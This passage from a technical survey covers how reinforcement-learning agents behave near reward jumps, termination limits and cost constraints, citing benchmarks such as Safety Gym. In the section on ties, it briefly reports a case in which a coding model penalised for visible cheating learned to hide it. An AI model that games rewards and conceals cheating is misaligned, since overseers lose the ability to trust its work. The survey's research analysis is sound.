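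Suh and colleagues propose mixing the two estimates, with a check that stops the simulator's gradient from dominating when it differs too much from the sampled one. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, questioned whether bias from jumps is the main obstacle. They developed a simpler test that switches estimators in non-smooth regions. On robot control tasks with differentiable physics, they also got strong results by weighting the estimates according to their variance at each time step, without looking for jumps. That suggests variance was the bigger problem in those tasks. Variance weighting would not help in the car example, because the estimate with the lowest variance there is the one that is always wrong.

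### The cliff-walking grid

Other algorithms learn to estimate the expected return of each action and favour the action with the highest estimate. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018) includes a well-known example of how such methods behave near a large penalty.

The world is a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner. The ten cells between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The shortest safe route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, while a route along the top row takes 17. While learning, the agent usually takes the action it rates highest, but on 10% of steps it picks one of the four directions at random.

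Q-learning and SARSA differ in one term. After a move that brings reward r and leads to state s′, each algorithm shifts its estimate for that move towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′

SARSA: r + γ·Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Here Q is the current estimate of the return from an action, and γ is 1. Q-learning assumes that the agent will choose the best action from the next cell onwards. A cell on the edge that is five moves from the goal is therefore worth −5, as if the agent never made an exploratory move over the edge. These values are correct for an agent that doesn't explore, and Q-learning learns the path along the edge.

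SARSA's estimates include the random moves. In each of the ten cells above the cliff, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping off, an average loss of 2.5 points. Walking the whole edge therefore loses about 25 points to falls, while the route along the top row takes only four extra moves, so SARSA learns to walk through the upper part of the grid.

During training, Q-learning scores worse than SARSA because it walks along the cliff edge, which would be safe without exploration, and its random moves keep making it fall. If the agent gradually stops making random moves, both algorithms end up walking along the edge. SARSA therefore stays away from the cliff only because it explores. If the floor were slippery, the slips would be part of the environment, and Q-learning would allow for them too.

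### How a neural network blurs a step

In the grid, the agent keeps a separate estimate for each cell, so its estimates can jump by any amount at the edge. A neural value function shares its parameters between neighbouring states and tends to smooth the jump into a gradual change.

Suppose a network has learned to predict the return from each stopping point on the track with no slip and a penalty of 10. Its predicted penalty follows an S-curve instead of a step at 1 metre, rising from 2.7 at 2 cm before the mark to 7.3 at 2 cm past it. The network therefore undervalues the permitted position by 2.7 points and overvalues the forbidden one by the same amount. A car that uses these predictions stops at 0.876 metres, 12 cm short of the mark, even though nothing on the track is random. The smoothing creates an unintended margin whose width depends on the network and the data.

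The blur can also help, because many algorithms for continuous actions improve the policy by following the slope of such a network, and an exact step would give them no slope to follow. But the slope depends on how well the network fits the data, so it may be a poor guide to the actual risk. If training includes few runs past the mark, the network may place the step too far into the zone, and the policy then moves into the zone until new data corrects the estimate.

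A value network can mislead a policy near a boundary even when the reward has no jump. *Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Bo, Huang and Lu, 2026) trains a controller for a simulated reservoir. The water level x varies randomly between −1 and 1, and walls at both ends push it back inside. The reward rate, −5x², is smooth, and the best controller always moves the level towards zero as fast as it can.

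At the walls, the true value function has zero slope. Bo and colleagues compared an ordinary value network with one they penalised for a nonzero slope there and one designed to have zero slope there. Both changes made learning more stable in many runs. But training could also drive the policy quickly to the boundary and leave it there for a long time, especially when the zero slope was built into the network. This is probably because the controller's update depends on how the value changes with the water level. At a wall the value doesn't change, so every action looks equally good.

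Bo and colleagues did not see the problem in their next two tasks, which had two and five connected reservoirs and a logarithmic penalty near the walls. For each reservoir in the two-reservoir task, the penalty is −0.03·ln(1 − x² + 0.001). It is close to zero in the middle, 0.05 at x = 0.9, and 0.21 at the wall, where the quadratic penalty is 1. Its slope reaches 60 at the wall, compared with 2 for the quadratic penalty, but it is steeper than the quadratic only in roughly the last 1% of the range before the wall.

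Bo and colleagues point to the logarithmic penalty as the explanation, but the tasks that included it also had time-varying inflows, a penalty on control effort, and stronger random fluctuations. The stronger fluctuations alone would move the water level away from a wall more often. Rerunning the single-reservoir task with the logarithmic penalty added would have been a cleaner test.

### Cliffs in the reward surface

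A small change in a policy's parameters can also cause a sharp drop in return. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) mapped how average return changes with the parameters of trained networks across 27 standard tasks, including simulated robots and Atari games. In games with sparse rewards, many of the reward surfaces were mostly flat or full of noisy spikes, which fits the lack of a slope on either side of a threshold.

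Sullivan and colleagues also saved checkpoints of the network at regular intervals during training and moved each one in the direction of its policy gradient, which they estimated from a million time steps. In almost every task, some checkpoints lay near a cliff, where the return held steady or rose over a short distance and then dropped sharply. They counted a drop as a cliff if the return fell by at least half within a small fixed distance, and by at least a quarter of the range across all the task's checkpoints.

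To test whether the cliffs affected learning, they resumed training for 2,048 time steps from 12 checkpoints beside cliffs and 12 others. They used two policy-gradient algorithms, A2C and PPO, of which only PPO limits how far one update can change the policy. The table gives the range of the average change in return across eight combinations of settings.

| Algorithm | From cliff checkpoints | From other checkpoints |
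| --- | --- | --- |
| A2C | −8.5% to −0.3% | −0.3% to +4.4% |
| PPO | −0.2% to +0.1% | −0.4% to +0.4% |

A2C lost return at the cliffs under all eight combinations and gained return elsewhere under seven. PPO's return hardly changed in either place. Sullivan and colleagues took this as support for a common explanation of PPO's success, that it avoids steps large enough to go over a cliff. PPO's failure to gain much from the safe checkpoints weakens that support. Some of the settings were also deliberately poor, to make the algorithms step far enough to reach a cliff, so the experiment does not measure how much cliffs harm well-tuned training.

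These cliffs can also occur without jumps in the reward. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) offers a likely explanation based on curvature. In tests of the PPO and SAC algorithms on 12 tasks, the training objective curved sharply in a few directions and was nearly flat in the rest, and the policy gradient lay largely in the sharply curved ones. For PPO, the 100 most curved directions made up about 2% of the parameter space but contained a much larger share of the gradient.

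An algorithm that follows the gradient therefore tends to move where the slope changes fastest, and a step that is slightly too long can turn a gain into a loss. These measurements are of the objective that the algorithm optimises, while Sullivan and colleagues measured the return itself. The objective and the return usually move together, but this is an assumption. Jumps in reward may still contribute to some cliffs. The most extreme cliffs appeared in simple balancing tasks such as CartPole, where the episode ends once the pole tips too far.

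### Are ties to blame instead?

Xu argues in *The Policy Cliff* that instability comes from ties between actions rather than from discontinuities in the reward. An agent that chooses at random among tied actions still changes its behaviour suddenly when a small change in the reward breaks the tie. If it was choosing evenly among m actions, breaking the tie in favour of one shifts (m − 1)/m of the probability to that action, which is at least half.

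As a remedy, Xu analyses an entropy bonus, which is an extra reward for acting randomly. The best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α sets the size of the bonus. Xu proves that if no reward changes by more than ε, the probabilities in any state shift by at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)).

In the earlier choice between the detour and the route through the zone, raising the penalty P from 1.99 to 2.01 switched the best policy completely. With an entropy bonus of α = 1, the same change lowers the share of runs through the zone only from 50.2% to 49.8%. The drawback is that the car still drives through the zone in 38% of runs at P = 2.5, where the detour is half a point better.

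Xu's evidence from trained models is less firm than the proofs. Xu trained a large language model with three reward models, for safety, human values and general tasks, then trained another with a slightly altered safety model. Scores shifted across many safety and human-values tests, and they also shifted when Xu instead removed about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. Ties would produce such shifts, but Xu trained only one model per setting, so ordinary variation between training runs could account for some of the difference. Xu also uses the theory to interpret a published case in which a coding model that lost reward for visible signs of cheating learned to hide the cheating. The theory is about small reward changes, and Xu accepts that the size of this one is unknown.

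On the track, Xu is right about where the best policy lies. The best aim moves to the far end when the step penalty falls below 1.125 or the hinge weight falls below 1. In both cases, a tie causes the switch, which does not require the jump in reward.

Xu's theorems compare optimal policies, so they don't cover what training does after the optimum switches. When the hinge weight drops below 1, every small step forward improves the return, so the car moves gradually to the new optimum. When the step penalty drops below 1.125, there is still a trough in the return past the mark, so the car stays where it is. The jump also makes the slope hard to estimate, even when the reward function is fixed and no actions are tied. Ties can therefore explain an abrupt change in the best policy, but whether an algorithm finds that policy also depends on the shape of the reward.

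### When a stepped reward learns faster

*Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* compares several rewards for tuning a CERN accelerator and reports that, despite these difficulties, one made entirely of steps reached the optimum faster than comparable continuous ones. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

The trained agents did work well in simulation. One adjusted two phases and the other a voltage. Each reached the target in all 50 of its test episodes, taking an average of 3.6 steps for the phases and 1.6 for the voltage. On the real machine, they also needed a separate network to make a first correction when the starting phases were far off.

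The reward's bands explain much of this. With a single threshold, every setting that misses the target scores the same, so the agent learns nothing until it hits the target by chance. Suppose instead the bands, from worst to best, give −4, −3, −2 and −1 per step, and the target gives +100. Moving from the worst band to the next raises the reward by one point on every later step, so the agent has something to learn from long before it first reaches the target. The reward is still flat within each band, but the agent only has to find the next edge, which is much closer than the target.

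The agent's actions were also large enough to reach those edges. Training episodes began with phase errors of up to 10 degrees, and one action could change each phase by up to 10 degrees, so random actions would often move the beam from one band to another. The team also fixed the size of the entropy bonus, which keeps some randomness in the policy, throughout training, and they report that this sped up learning. The conditions that make a step hard to learn from, small deviations and few crossings, were therefore largely absent.

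The direction of the jumps matters too. Every step in the CERN loss rewarded progress towards the target, and crossing the last one ended the episode with success. The car on the track gains by moving towards its jump and loses by crossing it, so it has to judge how close it can safely go. The CERN agents faced this conflict only at the limits of the permitted settings, which lay far from the target. They could also overshoot a band's edge without harm, as long as they landed in a better band. The team still had to choose the number of bands, their thresholds and their reward values by trial and error.

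## Why do agents end the episode or stop moving when a limit is near?

For the CERN agent, the end of an episode meant success. Many designers also end the episode when an agent breaks a safety limit, since simulating a robot after it has fallen over is of little use. If the remaining rewards are negative, the agent gains by breaking the limit, unless a termination penalty outweighs the gain.

### What ending an episode is worth

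Suppose the car loses 1 point per step, a common way to make an agent hurry, and 100 steps remain. With γ = 0.99, driving around until time runs out is worth

−(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹⁹) = −(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ −63.4.

If touching the hazard ends the episode at once, touching it is the better choice for any termination penalty below 63.4. If the hazard is ten steps away, the car can avoid only the last 90 steps, and the break-even penalty falls to 59.5.

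The break-even penalty also falls as time runs out. With a penalty of 50, the best policy is to break the limit by driving into the hazard while 69 or more steps remain, and to avoid the hazard when fewer remain.

A reachable goal can remove the problem. If the car can reach the goal in 30 steps and earn 100 points there, continuing is worth about +48, which is better than ending the episode early. But an untrained car rarely reaches the goal and mostly loses points, so it may learn to end episodes before it learns to drive to the goal.

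Positive rewards reverse the incentive. If the car earns 1 point per step, ending the episode with 100 steps left loses it 63.4 points, so the limit needs no extra penalty. But the car also earns points for surviving whether or not it does anything useful. If reaching the goal ends the episode and gives a bonus of 50, the car earns more by staying away from the goal.

Positive rewards can also favour standing still. Suppose a legged robot earns 1 point per step for standing and 1.1 for walking, with no time limit, and a fall ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing is worth 100 points and walking is worth 1.1/(1 − 0.99(1 − p)), where p is the chance of falling at each step. If p exceeds about 0.1%, the robot does better by standing still. Language-model agents that quit early to stay within a budget face a similar trade-off.

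When a policy can end the episode, adding a constant to all rewards can change whether it is worth continuing. If every episode had the same length, the constant would increase every policy's return by the same amount, so it wouldn't change which policy is best.

### Costs and rewards in a pendulum task

In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019) plotted the effect of termination for a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. At each step, the controller applies a torque of θ times the pendulum's angle from vertical. Since θ is the controller's only parameter, a single curve of score against θ shows where the local optima are.

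In one version of the task, the controller loses α² + τ² points per step, where α is the angle in radians and τ is the torque. The best value of θ is about −0.1, which pushes the pendulum back towards upright. A false optimum also exists near θ = 0, where the pendulum hangs down and the motor does nothing. Hämäläinen and colleagues compare this to a simulated humanoid that rests on the ground because moving takes too much effort.

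They then ended the episode whenever the angle exceeded 2 radians, or about 115 degrees. This created a new local optimum at θ = 0.5, where the motor pushes the pendulum away from upright until the episode ends. A pendulum hanging straight down loses π², or 9.9 points, at every step, so a controller that cannot balance it avoids a large loss by ending the episode quickly. Adding a bonus for every step within the limit removed this local optimum.

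In another version, the controller earns exp(−α²) + exp(−τ²) points per step, where α is the pendulum's angle and τ is the motor's torque. If it lets the pendulum hang down with the motor off, it earns almost nothing for the angle but a full point for using no torque, which is half the maximum. Ending the episode at 2 radians removed this false optimum because the controller could no longer collect that point while the pendulum hung down.

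Hämäläinen and colleagues therefore suggest combining termination with positive rewards by default, so that the designer doesn't have to tune a bonus or a penalty. However, learning can be slower. In a related task, an optimiser that chose the whole sequence of torques directly made slower progress with the exponential rewards than with the costs.

### How large a penalty is enough?

If rewards are negative, the termination penalty must be at least as large as the loss the agent could avoid by quitting. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (Traue, Book and colleagues, 2019) gives a general formula for this penalty. The toolbox simulates electric motors and ends the episode when a quantity such as the current exceeds a safe limit. Some of its reward functions range from −1 to 0, depending on how closely the motor follows its target.

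The worst possible future under such a reward is −1 at every step forever, which adds up to −1/(1 − γ), or −100 when γ = 0.99 and −1,000 when γ = 0.999. A penalty of this size ensures that breaking the limit is never better than continuing. The software also offers rewards between 0 and 1, for which a penalty of zero is enough because continuing can't earn the agent less than zero.

However, a sufficient penalty does not ensure that an agent learns to respect the limit. Traue and colleagues trained ten agents to control a motor's speed with a reward from the 0-to-1 group. After 7.5 million steps, the agents still broke limits as often as at the start. Traue and colleagues suggest that the best control uses the highest permitted current, so a little exploration noise is enough to push the current over the limit. But they also reduced the noise during training, which should have made violations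 rarer, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They conclude that the agents had not learned to stay within the limits.

### Termination penalties in insulin control

Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, trained agents to choose insulin doses every five minutes for simulated people with type 1 diabetes. The reward was the negative of a risk score that rises as blood glucose becomes too low or too high. The episode ended if glucose fell below 10 or rose above 1,000 mg/dL, levels that would endanger a real patient's life. Since the reward was always negative, an agent could limit its total loss by pushing glucose past either limit as quickly as possible.

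To prevent this, Fox and colleagues added a termination penalty of −100,000. With their discount factor of 0.99, a constant risk score of 25 adds up to −2,500, so the penalty is 40 times the loss the agent would avoid by escaping that state.

They tested the penalty on six of the simulated patients by counting catastrophic failures, meaning runs in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL. The failure rate was 4.2% without the penalty and 0.2% with it. Most runs avoided catastrophe even without the penalty, probably in part because insulin takes time to act, so glucose has to pass through very risky levels before the episode ends. An agent that controls glucose well would lose more reward on the way down than it would save by ending the episode. The incentive to end it is stronger for an agent that controls glucose badly, as most do early in training.

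Even with the penalty, performance varied greatly during training. When Fox and colleagues tested the final version of each agent for all 30 patients, almost half the runs ended in catastrophic failure. They reduced the failure rate to 0.07% by saving versions throughout training, discarding any that let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL in a separate trial, and choosing the lowest-risk version from the rest.

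When Fox and colleagues adapted trained agents to new patients, they removed the penalty and added 100 to every reward. The agent then earns a positive reward for continuing whenever the risk score is below 100, so it loses reward by ending the episode. They report that removing the penalty made returns more consistent and the policy gradient steadier. This fits the earlier calculation for the car, in which a large penalty on rare runs made the gradient estimate noisy. The adapted agents failed in 0.22% of runs, compared with 0.07% for agents trained from scratch, but they had only a sixth as much training on each patient. The comparison therefore doesn't show which reward is safer.

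Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a penalty that shrinks as the episode goes on. Their diabetes simulator ends an episode when glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL and subtracts 2 points for each remaining step. Training episodes last one day, or 288 steps, so the penalty is 576 points at the start and 24 points with an hour to go.

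The penalty of 2 points per remaining step suits their reward function because it nearly matches the worst steady loss from doing nothing. If the agent gives no treatment while glucose is high, it loses 0.005 points per step for each mg/dL above 180, or 2.1 points per step at 600 mg/dL. An agent that keeps choosing harmful doses could lose more than that, but it could also stop choosing them.

### Constraints as Terminations

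Ending the episode at every violation is impractical for a robot with many limits, because an untrained robot breaks some of them all the time. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, developed a graded alternative called Constraints as Terminations, which is the source of the termination probability δ in the lunar-robot paper. The simulation continues after a violation, and each round of training has five steps:

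1. Simulated robots act under the current policy and record their rewards and violations.
2. For each limit, the algorithm divides the size of the violation by a running average of the largest recent violations. It caps the result at 1 and multiplies it by a maximum probability chosen for that limit. The largest value across all the limits is δ.
3. The algorithm multiplies the reward at that step by 1 − δ.
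4. It also records δ in place of the usual yes-or-no signal that the episode has ended, which scales all later rewards by 1 − δ as well.
5. PPO updates the policy from these altered records.

For example, suppose a joint applies 3.5 newton-metres of torque when the limit is 3. If the average largest violation is 2 newton-metres and the maximum probability is 0.25, then δ = 0.25 × 0.5/2 = 0.0625. The robot loses 6.25% of its reward from that step onwards. After ten such steps, it keeps about 52% of its later reward. Because the loss grows with the violation, the robot gains from reducing a violation even before it is back within the limit.

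As the robot improves, its largest violations shrink, so the same excess gives a higher δ. If the average largest violation falls to 0.5 newton-metres, δ in the example rises to 0.25. The penalty therefore starts as a gentle slope, which is easy to learn from, and becomes more like a step as training goes on.

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained the four-legged robot Solo-12 with more than 60 constraint terms. They set the maximum termination probability to 1 for collisions and excessive foot forces, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the other limits. In simulation on flat ground, the robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time and earned a total reward of 683. When trained with a more complex method that adds constraint penalties to the training objective, it exceeded the limit 8% of the time and earned 593.

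The robot received no reward under stricter versions of CaT, either when any violation was certain to end the reward or when the maximum probability of ending it was 1 for every limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never gets any reward to learn from.

They also tested trained policies on a real robot. In one version, the robot earned reward for moving at the commanded speed, and in the other, the commanded speed was a constraint.

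| Role of commanded speed | Sideways stairs: success | Sideways stairs: time over torque limit | All obstacles: success | All obstacles: time over torque limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward | 42.5% | 0.3% | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Constraint | 85.0% | 1.8% | 90.6% | 1.7% |

When speed was a reward, the robot often stopped instead of climbing the stairs sideways. This resembles the earlier calculation, in which a legged robot did better by standing still once walking became risky. When speed was a constraint, standing still violated it and reduced future reward, so the robot had more reason to try the stairs. It succeeded twice as often, but it also spent more time above its torque limit.

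### When breaking a limit shrinks a loss

Multiplying rewards by 1 − δ discourages violations only if the rewards are positive, because it shrinks losses too. A single violation at δ = 0.5 would cut a future loss from 63.4 to 31.7.

Chane-Sane and colleagues avoid this by assuming that rewards are never negative, and they note that a designer can shift any reward with a lower bound to meet this condition. But many robot rewards include penalties, for example for power use or jerky movements. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (October 2026) explains why such penalties are a particular problem here. Higher joint torque or speed uses more power and makes the robot more likely to exceed its torque and speed limits, so CaT reduces the power penalty just when the robot is using the most power.

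The incentive reverses only if the robot's reward is negative overall. If a step earns 3 points for the task and loses 1 for power, δ = 0.5 halves the total from 2 to 1, so the robot still loses a point by breaking the limit. If δ did not also scale down the power penalty, the robot would lose 1.5 points, so the deterrent is weaker than intended.

The lunar-robot paper proposes making every term in the reward non-negative. Instead of a penalty on power P, the robot gets a reward proportional to exp(−P/μ), where μ sets the scale. If μ is 100 watts, the robot gets the full reward at zero power, 37% of it at 100 watts, and 5% at 300 watts. The total reward is then never negative, so multiplying it by 1 − δ can only reduce it.

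This does not restore the incentive to save power during a violation. When δ = 1, the robot earns nothing on that step regardless of how much power it uses, just as with a penalty. The robot may also gain more task reward by breaking a limit than it loses through δ. Because δ depends only on the worst violation, a robot that is already far over one limit loses nothing extra by slightly exceeding another.

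The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to move its hand to a target position under lunar gravity. In 5,000 test episodes on easy terrain, it never fell, hit anything with a part other than its feet, or landed with too much force. The table shows how often it broke some of its other limits, compared with a policy trained without those limits.

| Limit | Time in violation, trained with limits | Time in violation, trained without them |
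| --- | --- | --- |
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Leg joint speed | 0% | 4.89% |
| Leg position | 6.45% | 38.60% |
| Body speed | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Foot slipping | 2.52% | 4.27% |

The figure for body speed is high because the limit conflicts with the task. At 0.25 metres per second, the robot could travel 2.5 metres in the ten seconds it had, and the farthest targets were 2.5 metres away. To reach them in time without breaking the limit, it would have had to move at top speed from the start.

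These results show that the limits changed the robot's behaviour, but they don't show how much the non-negative rewards contributed, because the comparison policies had fewer limits but the same kind of reward. A direct test would be to train another robot with the same limits and ordinary power penalties.

### Parking at a frontier

Safety filters can leave a robot stuck by changing its actions, but an agent can also stop at a boundary because it earns the most reward there. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in robots that learn in a simulator and then collect real-world data with a fixed policy. The most useful data come from the edge of the region where the simulator is reliable, but further out the robot might get into a situation it cannot recover from.

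A simple approach is to reward the car for being near this edge, or frontier. Suppose it earns 1 point for every step in a narrow strip around the hazard. Parking in the strip earns 100 points in discounted reward, while driving around the hazard earns about 95 if the car slips out of the strip on 5% of steps. Parking is therefore the better policy, even though the designer wanted data from the whole frontier.

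Roknilamouki and colleagues instead reward the direction of movement. They assume that a smooth function U measures how uncertain the simulator is at each position, and they choose a target level U* that defines the frontier. When the robot moves by Δs, it receives an additional reward of

α·(∇U · Δs) + β·(W∇U · Δs),

where ∇U is the direction in which uncertainty rises fastest and W turns that direction by 90 degrees, so that it points along the frontier. (This is the two-dimensional case. In higher dimensions, the designer has to choose among several possible directions.)

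The weight α equals tanh(U* − U). It is positive in familiar territory and negative beyond the frontier, so it rewards movement towards the frontier from either side. The weight β equals 1 − |tanh(U − U*)|. It rewards movement along the frontier and is largest there.

For example, suppose the uncertainty at the frontier rises by 2 units per metre towards the hazard. A car on the frontier earns 0.2 points for driving 10 centimetres along it in the rewarded direction and loses 0.2 for driving as far the other way. It earns nothing for standing still or for driving straight towards the hazard.

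Without the W term, the reward would not encourage the car to keep moving. Roknilamouki and colleagues prove that a reward based only on the gradient of U adds up to zero along any path that stays on the frontier, because the total depends only on the uncertainty at the start and end. The same holds with the weight α, since α depends only on U.

The W term, by contrast, adds to the car's reward on every lap. If the frontier is a circle with a radius of 1 metre, each lap earns 2 × 2π, or about 12.6 points before discounting. The car could therefore circle forever instead of driving to its goal, unless the task reward is large enough to outweigh these points.

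In a two-dimensional navigation test, the trained agent moved along the frontier without going deep into the uncertain region and still headed for its goal. Roknilamouki and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. They specified the uncertainty function by hand, but a real robot would have to estimate it, and an error in the estimate would misplace the frontier.

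## What do safe reinforcement learning benchmarks show about policies trained against a cost limit?

A boundary can also be a limit on total cost instead of a place. In a constrained Markov decision process, the car may drive through hazards as long as its average cost per episode stays within the cost limit. Researchers have trained many policies against such limits on simulated benchmark tasks, so we can check whether those policies end up at the limit, as the car on the track did.

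### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Safety Gym has three robots: Car, the four-legged Doggo, and the simpler Point, which can only turn and move forwards or backwards. Each can reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Besides hazards, the floor may hold fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Their positions change randomly between episodes, so a robot can't memorise a safe route. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches the current one.

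Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on newer software as *Safety-Gymnasium* and added robots and tasks. In the speed tasks, a robot earns more reward by moving faster but incurs a cost above a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward by following a circle, but walls that it can pass through cut off the circle's sides. The best permitted path therefore runs along the walls for part of each lap. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark for comparing safe-learning algorithms, also builds on Safety Gym.

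In the Goal task, the car faces eight hazards at level 1. At level 2, it faces ten hazards and ten vases, and disturbing a vase also has a cost, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page.

Safety Gym's default cost of 1 or 0 per step, set in *engine.py*, does not depend on how deep the robot goes into a hazard. For their experiments, Ray and colleagues also merged the costs from all hazards and objects into one signal, so a car that touches a vase inside a hazard still incurs a cost of 1.

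By default, Safety-Gymnasium converts any positive cost to 1, so a robot incurs the same cost per step anywhere inside a hazard. Before that conversion, the documentation defines the cost as the hazard's radius minus the robot's distance from the hazard's centre. In a hazard with a radius of 30 centimetres, this is 0.01 per step at one centimetre inside the edge and 0.3 at the centre.

The usual limit of 25 allows a robot to spend 2.5% of its time in violation. A car that needs six steps to cross a hazard could cross four hazards per episode and stay within the limit. Under the graded cost, a car could spend a whole episode one centimetre inside a hazard and accumulate a cost of only 10. The behaviour that a limit of 25 permits therefore depends on how the designer counts the cost.

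### Why the best policy uses the whole budget

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy within the cost limit has an expected cost equal to the limit. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, at least one policy within the limit, and no policy within the limit that earns as much reward as the best policy overall.

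The proof works by mixing two policies. Suppose a careful policy spends 5 steps per episode in hazards and earns 10 points, while the best unrestricted policy spends 45 steps there and earns 20. At the start of each episode, the car picks the unrestricted policy with probability p and the careful one otherwise. Ignoring discounting, its average cost is 5 + 40p and its average reward is 10 + 10p. At p = 0.5, the cost is 25 and the reward is 15. Mixing in the unrestricted policy improves any policy whose cost is below the limit, so such a policy can't be the best.

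A single policy that randomises its actions in each state can give the car the same average number of visits to every state as the two policies combined, and therefore the same average reward and cost.

If the car had to keep to one of the two original policies instead of choosing between them at random, it would choose the careful one and leave 20 units of its budget unused. A neural network may also be unable to represent the best policy, and training may stop at a local optimum inside the limit. Fan and colleagues accept both points; their theorem describes the best policy, which training may not find.

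### An algorithm that aims for the limit

Fan and colleagues also designed an algorithm that steers towards the limit from either side. It uses two gradients: g_r, the direction that raises expected reward fastest, and g_c, the direction that raises expected cost fastest. Each update has two parts:

1. The algorithm removes from g_r the part that points along g_c. To a first approximation, following what remains raises the reward and leaves the cost unchanged.
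2. It adds a push along g_c, in proportion to the gap between the cost and the limit. The push lowers the cost when the policy is over the limit and raises it when the policy is under.

For example, suppose the policy has two parameters, with g_r = (3, 1) and g_c = (2, 0). Removing the component of g_r along g_c leaves (0, 1). If the cost is 10 below the limit and the weight on the push is 0.1, the push is (1, 0), so the update is (1, 1). This update raises both reward and cost, which is how the method is meant to use the spare budget to gain reward.

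But suppose g_r = (−3, 1), so that the policy could earn more by being safer. The update is still (1, 1). A small step in this direction changes the reward at a rate of −3 + 1 = −2, so the policy becomes less safe and earns less. Similarly, under the conditions of the convergence proof, the cost approaches the limit whether or not the limit restricts the reward. If the best policy incurred only 10 units of cost, the algorithm would still move the cost towards 25.

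Fan and colleagues tested the algorithm on the level-1 Goal task with the Point robot. It earned more reward than two earlier methods, CRPO and ESPO, and kept its cost near the limit, while their costs settled well below it. Fan and colleagues note that one task can't establish a general ranking. The choice of comparison methods also matters, because some older methods already land near the limit on this task. In Ji and colleagues' results, two methods based on Lagrange multipliers had average costs of 22.9 and 24.7. Comparing the algorithm with those two would show whether deliberately pushing towards the limit adds any benefit.

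### Where trained policies actually end up

Ji and colleagues tested eight constrained algorithms on the 20 level-1 navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, with a cost limit of 25. About one in eight of the resulting average costs was within 10% of the limit. The rest ranged from zero to more than five times it.

The table shows results for the car in the Goal task. PPO and TRPO both restrict how far each update can change the policy. PPO had no cost limit, while the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO use an adjustable multiplier on the cost. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead calculates a new penalty weight at every update.

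| Algorithm | Level 1: reward | Level 1: cost | Level 2: reward | Level 2: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no limit | 32.6 | 58.9 | 31.6 | 215.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 9.8 | 0.6 | 16.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27.5 | 27.3 | 3.3 | 47.2 |
| CPO | 26.2 | 40.7 | 3.6 | 32.6 |

At level 1, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 60% below the limit, and it earned about half as much reward as TRPO-Lagrangian, which slightly exceeded the limit. This result fits the theorem, though the two algorithms also differ in other ways. At level 2, each constrained algorithm in the table earned at most 12% of PPO's reward, and two of the three still exceeded the limit.

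The speed tasks were easier. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost there was 98% lower than PPO's, and its reward was 45% lower. Many policies in these tasks used little of their budget. With the simulated HalfCheetah robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 0 and a reward of 3,025, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 25 and a reward of 2,952. A policy can incur costs without earning any reward from them, so using the budget does not necessarily make it better.

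The original Safety Gym experiments show a similar trade-off. Ray and colleagues averaged results over all 18 tasks with hazards and compared each algorithm with unrestricted PPO. The Lagrangian methods removed 97% to 98% of the cost above the limit but earned only 24% to 33% as much reward. CPO earned 78% as much reward but removed only 41% of the excess cost, a shortfall that Ray and colleagues attribute to errors in its approximations. With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward, although unrestricted PPO had learned to walk to goals.

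### The multiplier as a control loop

Part of the scatter around the limit comes from the way the Lagrangian method works. It resembles a thermostat: it measures the average cost, compares it with the limit, and adjusts the multiplier λ. In each round of training,

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(cost − limit)),

where η is the multiplier's learning rate.

The multiplier λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling quickly. When the cost reaches the limit, λ is at its highest and the penalty is too strong, so the cost continues to fall. The multiplier then comes down, but it stays too high for a while and later becomes too low.

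In a simplified model of the cycle, the cost changes by −2(λ − 1) per round, so it holds steady at λ = 1, and η = 0.005. If the cost starts at 45 with λ = 1, it falls to about 5, returns to 45, and repeats this about every 63 rounds. It never settles because λ depends only on the sum of the cost's past excesses, not on its present level.

Control engineers call this integral control. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel added two terms to the multiplier to reduce the overshoot and oscillation. One is proportional to the current excess cost, and the other responds to how fast the cost is changing.

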